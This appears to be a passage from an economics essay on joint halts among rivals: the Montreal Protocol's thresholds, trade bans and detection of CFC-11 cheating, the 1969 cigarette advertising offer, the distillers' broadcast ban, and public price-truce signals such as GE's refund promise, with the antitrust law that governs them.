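The Protocol set dates and quantities for governments, which then imposed them on companies regardless of how any company read the evidence. Many officials doubted that it would take effect. In March 1987 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987) noted that 28 countries had signed the earlier framework treaty on ozone, the Vienna Convention, but only six to eight had ratified it.

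The negotiators responded with a threshold clause. The Protocol would start on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 countries had ratified it and they accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Otherwise, it would start 90 days after both conditions were met. The full text is in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

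The two-thirds share of consumption mattered more than the number of countries, because it meant the first members would not have to cut production while most of the world carried on. Britain had argued in the European Community for a 90 per cent threshold. An opposition MP complained that this would have given the Soviet Union a veto, according to Hansard (1988), the record of British parliamentary debates. At two-thirds, no middle-sized consumer could block the treaty alone.

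The EPA also made its limits conditional, proposing rules that would cut American production by half only if the treaty took effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, the agency's head, Lee Thomas, argued that other countries might see no need to join if the United States cut production on its own. A senator's spokesman objected that a delay in ratification abroad would leave the United States without controls.

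It was an odd threat, because the EPA's own estimates implied that the United States would gain by acting alone. The agency put the benefits of a lone American cut, including avoided cancer deaths, at well over $1 trillion and the costs at about $21 billion. Worldwide cuts would have brought the United States more than twice those benefits. In terms of the two games, the United States did best to halt whatever the others did, but it had much to gain by persuading them to halt too.

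The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol in April 1988, Japan in September and the Soviet Union in November. The European Community and seven of its members deposited their ratifications together on 16 December, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989 as planned. The Community had asked its members to ratify at the same time, so none of their chemical companies had to accept limits before the others.

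### The ban on trade with outsiders

A threshold gets a treaty started, but it does not stop a country from staying out and selling to everyone else. In 1988, British MPs worried that "CFC havens" would develop outside the Protocol. The Protocol's members agreed on four measures to prevent this.

- From 1990, they would not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty.
- From 1993, developing-country members could not export CFCs to those countries, and other members could no longer subtract such exports when calculating their consumption.
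- Within about four years, they would stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from outside.
- Within five years, they would consider a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. They later decided that this was impractical.

The measure on exports changed how a country's consumption was calculated. Consumption was production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 countries could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the protocol. If a country made 100 tonnes, imported nothing and sold 30 tonnes to an outsider, its official consumption was 70 tonnes before 1993 and 100 tonnes afterwards. Each tonne sold to an outsider therefore used up part of the limit for its own customers. A country that stayed out of the protocol could be exempted from the import bans if it kept to the limits and submitted figures to show it.

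The economist Scott Barrett argues that these trade bans turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which countries wanted to join if enough others did. To use invented numbers, suppose a country saves 2 units by staying out and keeping its cheap CFCs, while the trade bans cost it 5 units multiplied by the share of the world market inside the treaty. If a quarter of the market has joined, the bans cost the country only 1.25 units, so it stays out. Once the share passes 40 per cent, they cost it more than the 2 units it saves, so it does better to join.

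In this example, as in the assurance game, there are two stable outcomes: every country joins, or none does. The threshold clause moves countries from the second to the first, because the bans start only once countries with two-thirds of the market have joined.

Barrett also explains why the threat of a trade ban was believable. A trade ban usually hurts the country that imposes it, so rivals doubt that the country will enforce it. Here the members had their own reason to enforce the ban, since otherwise CFC production would have moved to non-members and undone the cuts. They hardly ever had to use the bans, because nearly every country joined. South Korea, which sold cars and electrical goods worldwide, joined in 1992, before the ban on products containing CFCs took effect.

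### Cuts that tightened, and money for poorer countries

The 1987 schedule froze consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The modest first steps gave companies time to test substitutes. The treaty also required a review of the science and technology in 1990 and at least every four years after that.

Members could tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it. The whaling convention had let any government escape a lower quota by objecting, and one objection could lead others to object. The Protocol allowed neither objections to these decisions nor reservations to the treaty itself. In London in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and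 in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

Poorer countries needed more than the threat of trade bans to join. They used few CFCs but expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators. The 1987 text gave them ten extra years to comply if they kept their use below 0.3 kilograms per person. One British MP calculated that growth in China, India and other developing countries could double world production within a decade, even if every country followed the rules.

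China and India stayed out of the Protocol at first. At the London meeting, the industrial countries agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of phasing out CFCs. The fund began work in 1991, and China joined the Protocol that year and India the next. In Jordan, for example, the fund helped hotels replace their CFC-based cooling systems, according to the World Bank's *Developing a national strategy for phasing out ozone-depleting substances (ODS)* (2014). By 2011 the Protocol's 197 members had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012).

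Luck also helped the treaty. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated production, and they expected to sell the replacements. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator or a computer, so customers could bear a higher cost. Electronics companies had insisted they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113, but soon found ways to use water or skip the cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The trade bans might not have held so well if giving up CFCs had been as expensive as the industry predicted in 1987.

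### Figures, smugglers and the air itself

The Protocol has no inspectors. Each member reports its production, imports and exports to the treaty's secretariat within nine months of the end of each year, and the secretariat works out whether the member has met its limits. When an MP asked in November 1988 how many CFCs Britain made, a minister answered that nobody published figures for single European countries. The Community total came from the chemical manufacturers' own federation, according to Hansard. The treaty's system was therefore good at showing only what governments and large companies disclosed.

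It was much worse at catching smugglers. The United States taxed CFCs from 1990, and by 1995 the tax was more than $5 a pound. Developing countries could still make them legally, and Russia did not close its last factories until 2000. Smugglers brought perhaps 10,000 tonnes or more a year into the United States in the mid-1990s, and customs officers in Miami ranked CFCs second only to illegal drugs by value. Many smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because importers could still bring in recycled CFCs legally. The two are chemically the same, so officers could not easily prove that a label was false. Others declared that their cargo was bound for another country, then sold it in the United States.

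CFC smuggling shrank as American prosecutors pursued the smugglers, the Russian factories closed and owners scrapped their old cars and cooling systems. In 1997 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to require licences for imports and exports, which let officials compare the importing country's records with the exporting country's.

Scientists detected the worst known breach by measuring the air. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about a fiftieth of the world's CFC-11 each year. In 2012 the atmosphere held roughly 235 parts per trillion, so with no new emissions the level would have dropped by 4 to 5 parts a year. It was falling by only about 2 because old foam and refrigeration equipment was still leaking. Scientists expected the fall to speed up as the leaks dwindled, but after 2012 it slowed by about half.

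In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American atmospheric agency NOAA and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen to about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, above their 2002 to 2012 average, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the source was in the north, and other gases in the same air pointed to eastern Asia. The group found that neither CFC-11 released by demolishing old buildings nor changes in the winds could account for the whole rise.

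The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using instruments on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Wind from eastern China carried extra CFC-11. They calculated that emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, because few other stations were close enough to likely sources.

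The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile phoned and visited Chinese foam manufacturers. Staff at 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative and made good insulation. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal workshops. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

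Detection therefore took about six years from the start of the rise to its publication, though the Chinese government might have found the workshops sooner if it had looked. Foam releases its CFC-11 slowly, so much of what the workshops made was still in the walls of buildings, and their output was far larger than the emissions that revealed them. The treaty survived the breach. The cheats were small firms saving money on insulation, and even six years of cheating gave no member a lead that others had to match.

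## Cigarette and liquor advertising: offers to leave the airwaves together

In July 1969 the American cigarette manufacturers offered to take all their commercials off television and radio together if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Competing companies have rarely made such a clear public offer to stop together. Anyone with a television can catch a company that breaks a promise to stay off it, whereas scientists needed years of air measurements to find the illegal CFC-11.

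### Health warnings and free airtime

On 11 January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health doctor, reported that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men. It also found that men who smoked had death rates 70 per cent higher than other men of the same age (Klebe, 1979, *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*). A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, announced plans to require a health warning on packets and in advertisements.

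Nine cigarette companies responded by setting up an advertising code and hiring Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to run it. Time reported that the administrator had to have no connection with the industry, and could veto any advertisement and impose penalties of up to $100,000. The code governed what advertisements showed, such as athletes smoking, but not how many each company bought. In *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, Doron calculates that the industry spent over $60 million a year more on advertising in 1964–71 than in 1956–63, an increase of half.

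The FTC put off its rule at the request of a House committee. In 1965 Congress required a warning on packets but barred the FTC until July 1969 from demanding one in advertisements.

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, brought the next challenge by complaining to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. Under the FCC's fairness doctrine, a station that aired one side of a controversial issue had to air the other side too. In June 1967 the FCC ruled that cigarette commercials presented one side of such an issue, so stations that carried them had to give a significant amount of free time to messages against smoking. Chief Judge Bazelon upheld the ruling on appeal in 1968. Doron estimated that the free airtime was worth $50 million a year.

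Americans had smoked a record 549 billion cigarettes in 1967. They smoked 546 billion in 1968 and 529 billion in 1969.

### Why no company stopped alone

Radio stations later sued to overturn the advertising ban that Congress passed. Gasch (1971) upheld it for a two-to-one majority in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell*. The dissenting judge, Skelly Wright, wrote that the companies' commercials won smokers from other brands effectively but seemed to have little effect on how many people smoked. By his account, a company that stopped advertising would lose customers to its rivals, while one that carried on would trigger more free messages against smoking.

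The companies had few other ways to compete. Six of them sold more than 99 per cent of American cigarettes. They earned about one and a half cents a packet, so cutting the price by one cent would have cost a company two thirds of its profit.

Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 a year equally. Advertising costs a company 10, and the free messages it triggers shrink the market by 5. A company that advertises alone takes four fifths of the sales. Their annual earnings, with company A's first, are:

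| | B stays off the air | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays off the air** | 50, 50 | 19, 66 |
| **A advertises** | 66, 19 | 35, 35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies end up with 35 instead of 50. Each spends 10 on advertising and loses 5 as its share of the lost smokers. If both stopped advertising, neither would lose anything, because each company's advertising only cancels out the other's. With whaling and CFCs, by contrast, stopping meant giving up sales.

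The argument holds only if commercials did not recruit smokers. Frank Saunders, a Philip Morris executive, said in 1971 that television advertising "was never designed to create new smokers", but his company had obvious reasons to say so. Senator Frank Moss of Utah, the industry's leading critic in the Senate, wanted the commercials off the air mainly because he thought they drew in young people.

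Investors saw that cigarette companies would benefit from a joint halt to broadcast advertising before any company offered one. In 1968 the stockbrokers Smith, Barney estimated that a ban on such advertising would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25 per cent at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60 per cent at Liggett and Myers and at Lorillard.

### The offer of July 1969

By the summer of 1969 the companies also faced regulators. The FCC had proposed banning cigarette commercials, and the FTC planned to require health warnings in all cigarette advertisements once the 1965 restriction expired on 1 July. The House had voted to block both agencies, but influential senators opposed its bill. In early July a board of the National Association of Broadcasters recommended phasing out cigarette commercials by 1973, as The Press' *U.S. Cigarette Advertising* (1969) reported.

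On 22 July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, appeared before Moss's subcommittee on behalf of the manufacturers. He said each company was "prepared to agree to discontinue" all cigarette advertising on television and radio in September 1970, when the main contracts ended (quoted in the trade magazine Broadcasting, 1969). The offer depended on a law declaring that such an agreement would not violate the antitrust laws. He added that the commercials could stop at any time after 31 December 1969 if the broadcasters released the companies from their contracts all at once.

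On paper this was an evidence condition, because the companies' promise depended on Congress passing a law. But the law they wanted would only have allowed them to make promises to one another, so Cullman was in effect asking for permission to arrange a joint halt. He spoke for all the companies and gave one date, so none of them had to go first or guess what the others intended.

Agreements between competitors to hold back can be illegal in the United States, and even an unanswered offer may be. Cullman told the senators that a government promise not to prosecute would not be enough, since private parties could still sue for triple damages. Broadcasters were the most obvious plaintiffs, as they earned about $225 million a year from cigarette commercials, according to *Tobacco*, a Time article from that July. Their association also planned to fight any antitrust exemption. Moss doubted that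 the companies needed one but thought the request reasonable. AI companies have since asked for similar protection.

Cullman's offer surprised the broadcasters. Network officials told Broadcasting that cigarettes brought in about a tenth of their gross revenue, all of it in prime time, and that the earliest sensible date to end the contracts was September 1970. They also said that no tobacco company had asked to cancel. The companies therefore risked little by offering an early date, because the broadcasters were likely to refuse it.

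Vincent Wasilewski, the broadcasters' president, demanded that cigarette advertising stop in every medium within a year. He also suspected that the industry would leave the air in return for the FTC dropping its plan to require warnings in newspaper and magazine advertisements. Moss replied that, as he understood it, the offer's only condition was antitrust protection. But the companies wanted most to avoid those warnings. Cullman argued that forcing a company to disparage its own product in every advertisement would defeat the purpose of advertising. The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, told the same hearing that his agency would hold off on the warnings until it reported to Congress in 1971.

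Congress banned the commercials itself instead of granting the exemption, so the companies needed no agreement and the broadcasters had no conspiracy to sue over. The Senate passed its version in December 1969 and approved the final text the following March by 75 votes to 9. President Nixon signed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act on 1 April 1970. According to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, Congress moved the planned start of the ban from 1 December to 2 January 1971 to accommodate certain televised events. The companies kept advertising past the September date Cullman had offered and stopped when the law required it.

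The threat of regulation clearly did much to bring the companies to the hearing, as it had with DuPont. But they also stood to gain from a joint halt whether or not the regulators acted, as long as every company was bound by it.

### Who gained

Time called the industry's offer a nearly unconditional surrender. Two years later, Wright thought the resulting law was a coup for the industry. The free messages against smoking ended along with the commercials, since the FCC's rule applied only to stations that carried cigarette advertising. The law also delayed the FTC's warnings and stopped states from imposing stricter rules on cigarette advertising and packaging.

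Wright, citing a Senate report, wrote that the companies could save about $250 million a year by leaving the air. They saved much less because they moved much of the money to print. Doron found that total advertising spending in 1971 was $80 million lower than in 1970. In July 1969, *Broadcasting* had asked 15 publishers and their representatives whether they would turn away cigarette advertising, and none intended to. The *Boston Globe* had decided on its own that May to stop taking new cigarette advertisements from 1970, but other big newspapers did not follow. The *Washington Post*'s television and radio stations had given up cigarette commercials, but the newspaper kept printing cigarette advertisements.

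Even that saving did not last. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, found that spending passed its old level within five years of the ban. He built a model in which companies choose their advertising each year while watching their rivals, and fitted it to the industry's record. The version published in the RAND Journal of Economics attributes 74 per cent of the rise after the ban to the way competition between the companies developed over time and 26 per cent to learning. Doron, however, writes that spending in the five years after 1971 stayed well below its 1964–71 average. The two accounts may differ in whether they allow for inflation, since prices rose by about 40 per cent between 1970 and 1975. In either case, the companies gradually rebuilt their spending in other media.

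The promise also had a gap. Moss asked Cullman whether it covered other products, such as little cigars, and Cullman doubted it. The law did not cover little cigars either, and Congress had to pass a second act in 1973 to take them off the air. Any company could see little cigar commercials as easily as cigarette commercials, but they were not a breach.

The ban probably reduced competition between the companies. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) compared several measures of competition before and after the ban and concluded that competition weakened. That fits *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999), a study of supply and demand which found that advertising had made the companies compete harder before 1971. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to keep buying the same brand, but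 also more sensitive to price.

Doron adds that the ban protected the six big companies from newcomers, who could hardly launch a national brand without television. This is plausible but hard to test, because almost nobody was challenging the six before the ban. Economists who studied tobacco companies' share prices have disagreed about whether investors expected the ban to make the companies more profitable.

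### Did people smoke more?

The ban on cigarette commercials cannot have caused the rise in smoking in 1970, because stations were still carrying both the commercials and the free messages against smoking that year. Americans smoked 536 billion cigarettes in 1970, up from 529 billion in 1969. Wright thought the ban had reversed a decline in smoking and blamed the loss of the messages, but he dated the end of the commercials to January 1970, a year too early.

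In Doron's longer record, total sales grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year in the five years after the ban, having fallen before it. But he measures the earlier fall, 2.6 per cent a year in 1968–70, per person, and the later rise in total cigarettes. The adult population was growing, so consumption per person rose by less than his comparison suggests. The growth also had other causes. Companies were promoting low-tar brands as safer, and Doron thinks people smoked more of them to get the same nicotine.

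*The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* found that advertising had no significant effect on the demand for cigarettes either before or after 1971. If so, removing the commercials would have done little to cut smoking. Comparing countries, Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimate that banning advertising in all media cuts tobacco use by about 6 per cent, but that a partial ban, like that of 1971, has little effect because companies switch to other media. They also found that advertising against smoking reduces it, so the loss of the free anti-smoking messages in 1971 probably kept some people smoking, though nobody has measured the number well.

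The joint halt was thus a good bargain for the companies but at best a mixed one for public health. Rivals can sincerely want to stop together because stopping suits them, and the people who pressed them to stop may still end up worse off.

### Liquor makers stay off the air

American distillers kept up a similar halt for decades without a law requiring it. Their trade association banned advertising on radio in 1936 and on television in 1948, according to the Minnesota Daily. The ban covered whiskey, vodka and other spirits, but brewers and winemakers could still advertise on radio and television.

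The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* noted in 1996 that no documents explain why the distillers adopted the ban. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, and they may have feared that commercials would revive calls for strict regulation. They may also have welcomed the savings, since no distiller had to match a rival's television campaign.

The ban hurt distillers more as television grew. An industry spokesman quoted in Bourbon+'s *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?* said brewers stepped up their television advertising while spirits lost market share, especially in the late 1980s and 1990s. By 1996, spirits sales had been falling for 15 years. Distillers still advertised heavily in other media, spending $87.8 million in the first half of that year. They were in the position of a cartel with strong competitors outside it, because brewers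 could still use television, the best advertising medium.

Seagram, the maker of Crown Royal whisky, broke the ban cautiously. In March 1996 it ran a commercial on cable television during a little-watched equestrian event. In June it showed the commercial on an NBC station in Corpus Christi, Texas, and later it added a station in New Hampshire after nine in the evening. According to *Other News* (Los Angeles Times, 1996), the company said the ban penalised spirits, since beer and wine faced no restrictions. It received about 100 calls about the Texas commercial, with mixed opinions.

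In June President Clinton asked the industry to keep the ban, but Seagram ignored him. The trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States, dropped the ban for everyone on 7 November, eight months after the first commercial and five months after the Corpus Christi one.

The council could hardly have missed Seagram's breach, but quick detection deters a firm only if it would rather no firm advertised than all of them did. Seagram wanted all distillers to be free to advertise, so it had no reason to fear that the others would copy it. The ban failed because the distillers had come to see the brewers, who had never joined it, as their main rivals.

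Politicians then tried to restore the ban through the FCC. The attorney general of Alaska asked it to prohibit liquor commercials, and ten other states and Puerto Rico filed similar petitions, according to the Cato Institute. In April 1997 Clinton urged the FCC to study the effect of the commercials on children. In his *Letter to the Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission* (1997) he praised the distillers for half a century of voluntary restraint. An FTC official had already said it would be hard to justify treating liquor differently from beer and wine. By April 1998 Seagram's commercials had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998).

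The big television networks kept refusing liquor commercials for more than five years after the distillers' own ban ended. The FCC had no authority over liquor advertising, but it licensed the networks' stations, so the networks had a reason to be careful. In December 2001, NBC became the first network to accept liquor commercials, in a deal with Diageo, the British company that makes Smirnoff vodka. It abandoned the plan within months under pressure from Congress, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

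## Price truces offered in public and the law against them

The cigarette makers asked Congress for protection before they would agree to stop advertising on television and radio together. Other American companies have simply announced that they would hold back if a competitor did too, usually on price cuts. A firm that stops discounting may lose customers to rivals that continue, just as a whaling company that stays in port may lose whales to those that sail. The announcement may also be illegal under American law.

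### General Electric's refund promise

In the 1950s more than 30 American makers of electrical equipment met secretly to fix the prices they charged power companies. Their products included large turbine generators, built-to-order machines that turn steam into electricity. The meetings ended in 1959, the year the Justice Department began investigating, according to *Competition and Collusion in Electrical Equipment Markets* (Lean, Ogur and Rogers, 1982), a study by Federal Trade Commission economists. Courts convicted 29 manufacturers in 1961, and customers brought almost 2,000 damages suits over the next four years (Time, *The High Cost of Price Fixing*).

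Prices had meanwhile collapsed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, had paid $34 per kilowatt for one generator, but similar machines soon cost about $14 (Time's *The Great Conspiracy*). After Allis-Chalmers left the business at the start of 1963, General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse were the only American manufacturers left, and they could not risk meeting again.

In May 1963 GE announced a new pricing policy. It published a price book from which anyone could work out the price of a generator, and a single multiplier that converted book prices into selling prices. It also promised to refund customers the difference if it sold to someone else for less within six months, and it brought in outside accountants to check. Westinghouse soon adopted a similar book and the same promise.

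The book made discounts easier to spot. Each generator had its own detailed specifications and took two or three years to build, as a federal judge noted in *Ohio Valley Electric Corp. v. General Electric Co* (1965). A low bid might therefore mean a discount or just a simpler machine. With the book, Westinghouse could calculate what GE should be charging for any order. This mattered because sellers probably found it harder to agree on prices for made-to-order equipment, which earned them lower profits than standard products in Lean and colleagues' data.

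The refund promise made discounts expensive. Suppose GE has sold ten generators in the past six months for $10 million each, at a profit of $2 million each. Another customer will buy from GE only at $9 million.

1. Without the promise, GE takes the order and earns $1 million.
2. With the promise, GE earns $1 million on the new order but owes ten earlier customers $1 million each, so it loses $9 million overall.
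3. GE therefore refuses the discount. Westinghouse can predict this, because GE's customers could sue for their refunds.
4. Westinghouse has less reason to cut its own prices, since it no longer expects GE to undercut it.

In general, if GE has *n* recent customers and earns *m* on each machine, a discount of *c* is profitable only when *m* − *c* > *nc*, which means *c* < *m* / (*n* + 1). In the example, the largest profitable discount is about $182,000, less than 2 per cent of the price.

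Salop (1982), in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, treats the refund as a penalty that removes the incentive to discount in a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, each firm earns 100 if both keep their prices high and 70 if both cut them, while a firm that discounts alone earns 140. A penalty of 50 reduces the 140 to 90, less than the 100 the firm would earn if both kept their prices high. The refund promise works like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, except that customers would collect, and they have good reason to look out for discounts.

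Power companies accepted the promise because each wanted protection against overpaying. But the more of them GE had promised to refund, the less it could afford to give anyone a discount, so the promise helped to keep prices high for all of them.

The promise also made it harder for GE to respond if Westinghouse offered discounts to a few selected customers, because GE could match them only by paying refunds to its own customers. In Salop's example, where only one firm makes the promise, that firm earns 80 and its rival, which charges a little less, earns 130. Both earn more than the 70 they made when they competed, so GE's policy could have raised its profits even if Westinghouse had not copied it. Once both companies had made the promise, neither could undercut the other cheaply.

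GE and Westinghouse charged nearly identical prices into the 1970s, but how much they gained is less clear. Lean and colleagues compared profits on eight kinds of electrical equipment, allowing for demand, market share and other influences. In their data for 1957–70, profits on turbine generators in 1964–70 exceeded the expected level by 7 to 10 per cent of sales. The secret meetings of 1957–59 had raised profits on all eight products by only 2 to 3 per cent of sales. When they added data from 1950 to 1956, however, the estimated gain from the public pricing policy fell to 3 per cent or less, which could have been due to chance. The policy probably raised profits, but the evidence is too weak to show that it worked better than meeting in secret.

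The Justice Department came to believe that the two companies were using the price books and refund promises to coordinate. It negotiated changes to *United States v. General Electric Company* (1962), the court order the companies had accepted after the price-fixing scandal, instead of bringing a new conspiracy case. GE's revised order, *United States v. General Electric Co* (1977), banned refund promises for 15 years. GE could not show its price book to outsiders, quote a price as a multiple of a book price or keep a copy of Westinghouse's book. For 25 years it could not publish anything meant to show it was willing to agree on prices with a rival. GE could still give any customer a discount, and it would no longer owe the others refunds. Westinghouse accepted similar terms. GE admitted nothing, and no court ruled on whether the companies' public policies amounted to an agreement.

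### An offer on an earnings call

Valassis and News America Marketing were the only two publishers of the coupon booklets that came with American Sunday newspapers. Until 2001 each had about half the market, and Valassis charged at least $6 a page for every thousand booklets, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Valassis Communications, Inc* (2006). In June 2001 Valassis raised its minimum to $6.30 and expected News America to follow. News America took some of Valassis's customers instead. Valassis dropped the increase after eight months and tried to win back its share, and by 2004 the price had fallen below $5.

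On 22 July 2004 Alan Schultz, the chief executive of Valassis, opened a conference call with stock market analysts by announcing a new strategy. Anyone could listen online, and Valassis knew that News America would be listening.

- Valassis would stop trying to regain half the market and settle for its current share, in the mid-40s per cent.
- It would charge whatever it had to in order to keep its existing customers.
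- From 26 July it would quote News America's customers at least $6 a page, well above the going rate.
- If a customer used both publishers, Valassis would compete for its usual share of the work and quote $6 for anything more.
- Four cheaper bids that it had already made to News America's customers would expire on 1 August.
- If News America kept going after Valassis's customers, the price war would resume.

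This was an offer to stop if News America stopped, with dates and a threat to resume. Schultz expected "concrete evidence of News America's intentions" to appear in the market soon, which was reasonable because customers would tell Valassis about any cheaper offer they received.

The FTC did not find enough evidence to charge that News America had accepted the offer, but in March 2006 it charged Valassis for making it. Valassis signed an order that barred it for 20 years from inviting a rival to fix prices or divide up customers, but it did not admit breaking the law. The two publishers later settled an antitrust lawsuit between them, agreeing to cooperate on direct mail and not to compete with bundled deals. CBS News' *Valassis-News America Deal Raises History of FTC Antitrust Issues* suggested that the FTC should look into that agreement too.

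Most of the FTC's earlier cases of this kind had involved private approaches. In its *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006), the FTC argued that News America may have found the public offer more believable than a private one, because securities law forbids companies to mislead investors on earnings calls. The FTC also noted that analysts had no use for the details Schultz gave about four outstanding bids and did not report them. It concluded that he had included them for News America.

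The truck rental company U-Haul made a less precise offer to its rival Budget. The two companies controlled more than 70 per cent of one-way truck rentals in the United States, according to the FTC. In 2006 U-Haul's chairman, Joe Shoen, told managers in a memo either to undercut Budget or to raise prices to "a fair rate", and to let Budget know in either case (Los Angeles Times, 2010). Budget did not raise its prices. On a call with analysts in 2008, Shoen suggested that U-Haul would keep its rates up as long as Budget did not take its market share. He added that Budget could charge 3 to 5 per cent less (FTC). In June 2010 U-Haul accepted a 20-year order without paying a penalty or admitting that it had broken the law.

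### A public offer that a rival took up

Harrington's *Collusion in Plain Sight* describes a case in which a public conditional statement changed a competitor's behaviour. In 2008 AirTran and Delta carried 92 per cent of the passengers at Atlanta's airport, and neither charged for a passenger's first checked bag. On 23 October an analyst asked AirTran's chief executive, Robert Fornaro, whether the airline would start charging. He said AirTran had the system ready but preferred "to be a follower", because its biggest competitor had no such fee. Asked whether AirTran would charge if Delta did, he said he would "strongly consider it".

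Delta had been studying the same fee. Its staff had estimated a 50 per cent chance that AirTran would match it, and at those odds they expected to lose $46 million. After the call, a Delta executive raised the estimate to 90 per cent, which turned the expected loss into a small profit. Delta approved the fee on 27 October and announced it on 5 November. A week later AirTran announced the same $15 fee, starting on the same day as Delta's.

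Fornaro had simply promised that AirTran would start charging if Delta did. The promise worked because Delta already wanted to charge and was held back mainly by doubt that AirTran would follow, much like a firm in the assurance game. But Delta's figures imply that the fee would have lost money unless the chance of a match was close to 90 per cent.

Passengers sued both airlines. The courts found their claim of collusion plausible but ruled for the airlines, because each could have made its decision independently. Harrington, who has worked as an expert for plaintiffs in similar cases, disagrees. Delta's internal documents make it hard to doubt that Fornaro's remarks influenced its decision, but the court had to decide whether the airlines had agreed.

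Companies have also publicly urged their whole industry to produce less, which is closer to a halt than raising prices is. In 2005 executives of the steelmaker Mittal urged competitors to manage supply together. Producers cut output that summer, and the head of Steel Dynamics said that everybody was, to some degree, "giving that pint of blood". Steel buyers sued eight producers and received settlements worth $193.9 million. From 2008 airline executives made similar appeals for "capacity discipline". The Justice Department opened an investigation in 2015 and closed it in 2017 without bringing a case. American and Southwest paid passengers a combined $60 million to settle a private suit. These appeals did not specify how much each company should cut, so companies had more reason to move cautiously and watch what the others did.

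### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It applies only to agreements. Two petrol stations can watch each other's signs and charge the same price without breaking the law, as long as each decides for itself. Executives who agree to fix prices can go to prison, and overcharged customers can sue for three times their losses.

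Courts rarely see a written agreement, so they look for other evidence, such as a company doing something that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same. Giving up a profitable activity in a joint halt may qualify, so the halt itself could help a plaintiff argue that the companies had agreed.

The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even when nobody has accepted it, under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. In *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz, Commissioner Kovacic, and Commissioner Rosch* (2010), three FTC commissioners stressed that the case U-Haul had settled concerned an invitation to collude, not a section 1 conspiracy. The FTC gives several reasons for pursuing offers that may have failed. Officials often cannot tell whether a rival has accepted, and even a refused offer can reveal what the speaker would like to do. The offers also serve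 no legitimate business purpose, so forbidding them does little harm. If a rival does accept, the FTC refers the case to the Justice Department for criminal investigation (FTC (2010)).

A private offer can also break section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers attempts to monopolise a market. In 1982 the head of American Airlines telephoned the head of Braniff, American's main competitor in Dallas, and told him to raise fares by 20 per cent, saying "I'll raise mine the next morning." Braniff's chief recorded the call. In 1984 an appeals court held that such an offer could be an illegal attempt to monopolise the market even though no agreement followed.

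A public statement is safest when a company announces a decision it has already made about its own business and sets no conditions on rivals, as DuPont did when it gave up CFCs in March 1988. DuPont's earlier promise to stop if the science showed harm would also have carried little legal risk, because it did not depend on what competitors did. The FTC has said it would probably not interfere with disclosures that securities law requires. Otherwise it considers the speaker's intent, the statement's likely effect and whether the company had a business reason to make it.

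Under Harrington's simpler test, a company invites collusion if it announces that its conduct depends on something a rival can influence, and if trade would suffer once both acted on the announcement. So a company that says "we will stop selling this product if our competitors stop" is inviting collusion, whatever its motive. The FTC's approach is more lenient toward a company that is really addressing the public or lawmakers. Calling for a law is safer still, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies may jointly lobby for rules that restrict competition.

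### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court gave companies that stop together for safety's sake little reason to expect leniency. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued, unsuccessfully, that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and make buildings and bridges less safe.

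The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that a defendant may argue that a restriction helps competition but not that competition itself is harmful, because the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Anyone who thinks an industry is too dangerous for ordinary competition has to persuade Congress to make an exception.

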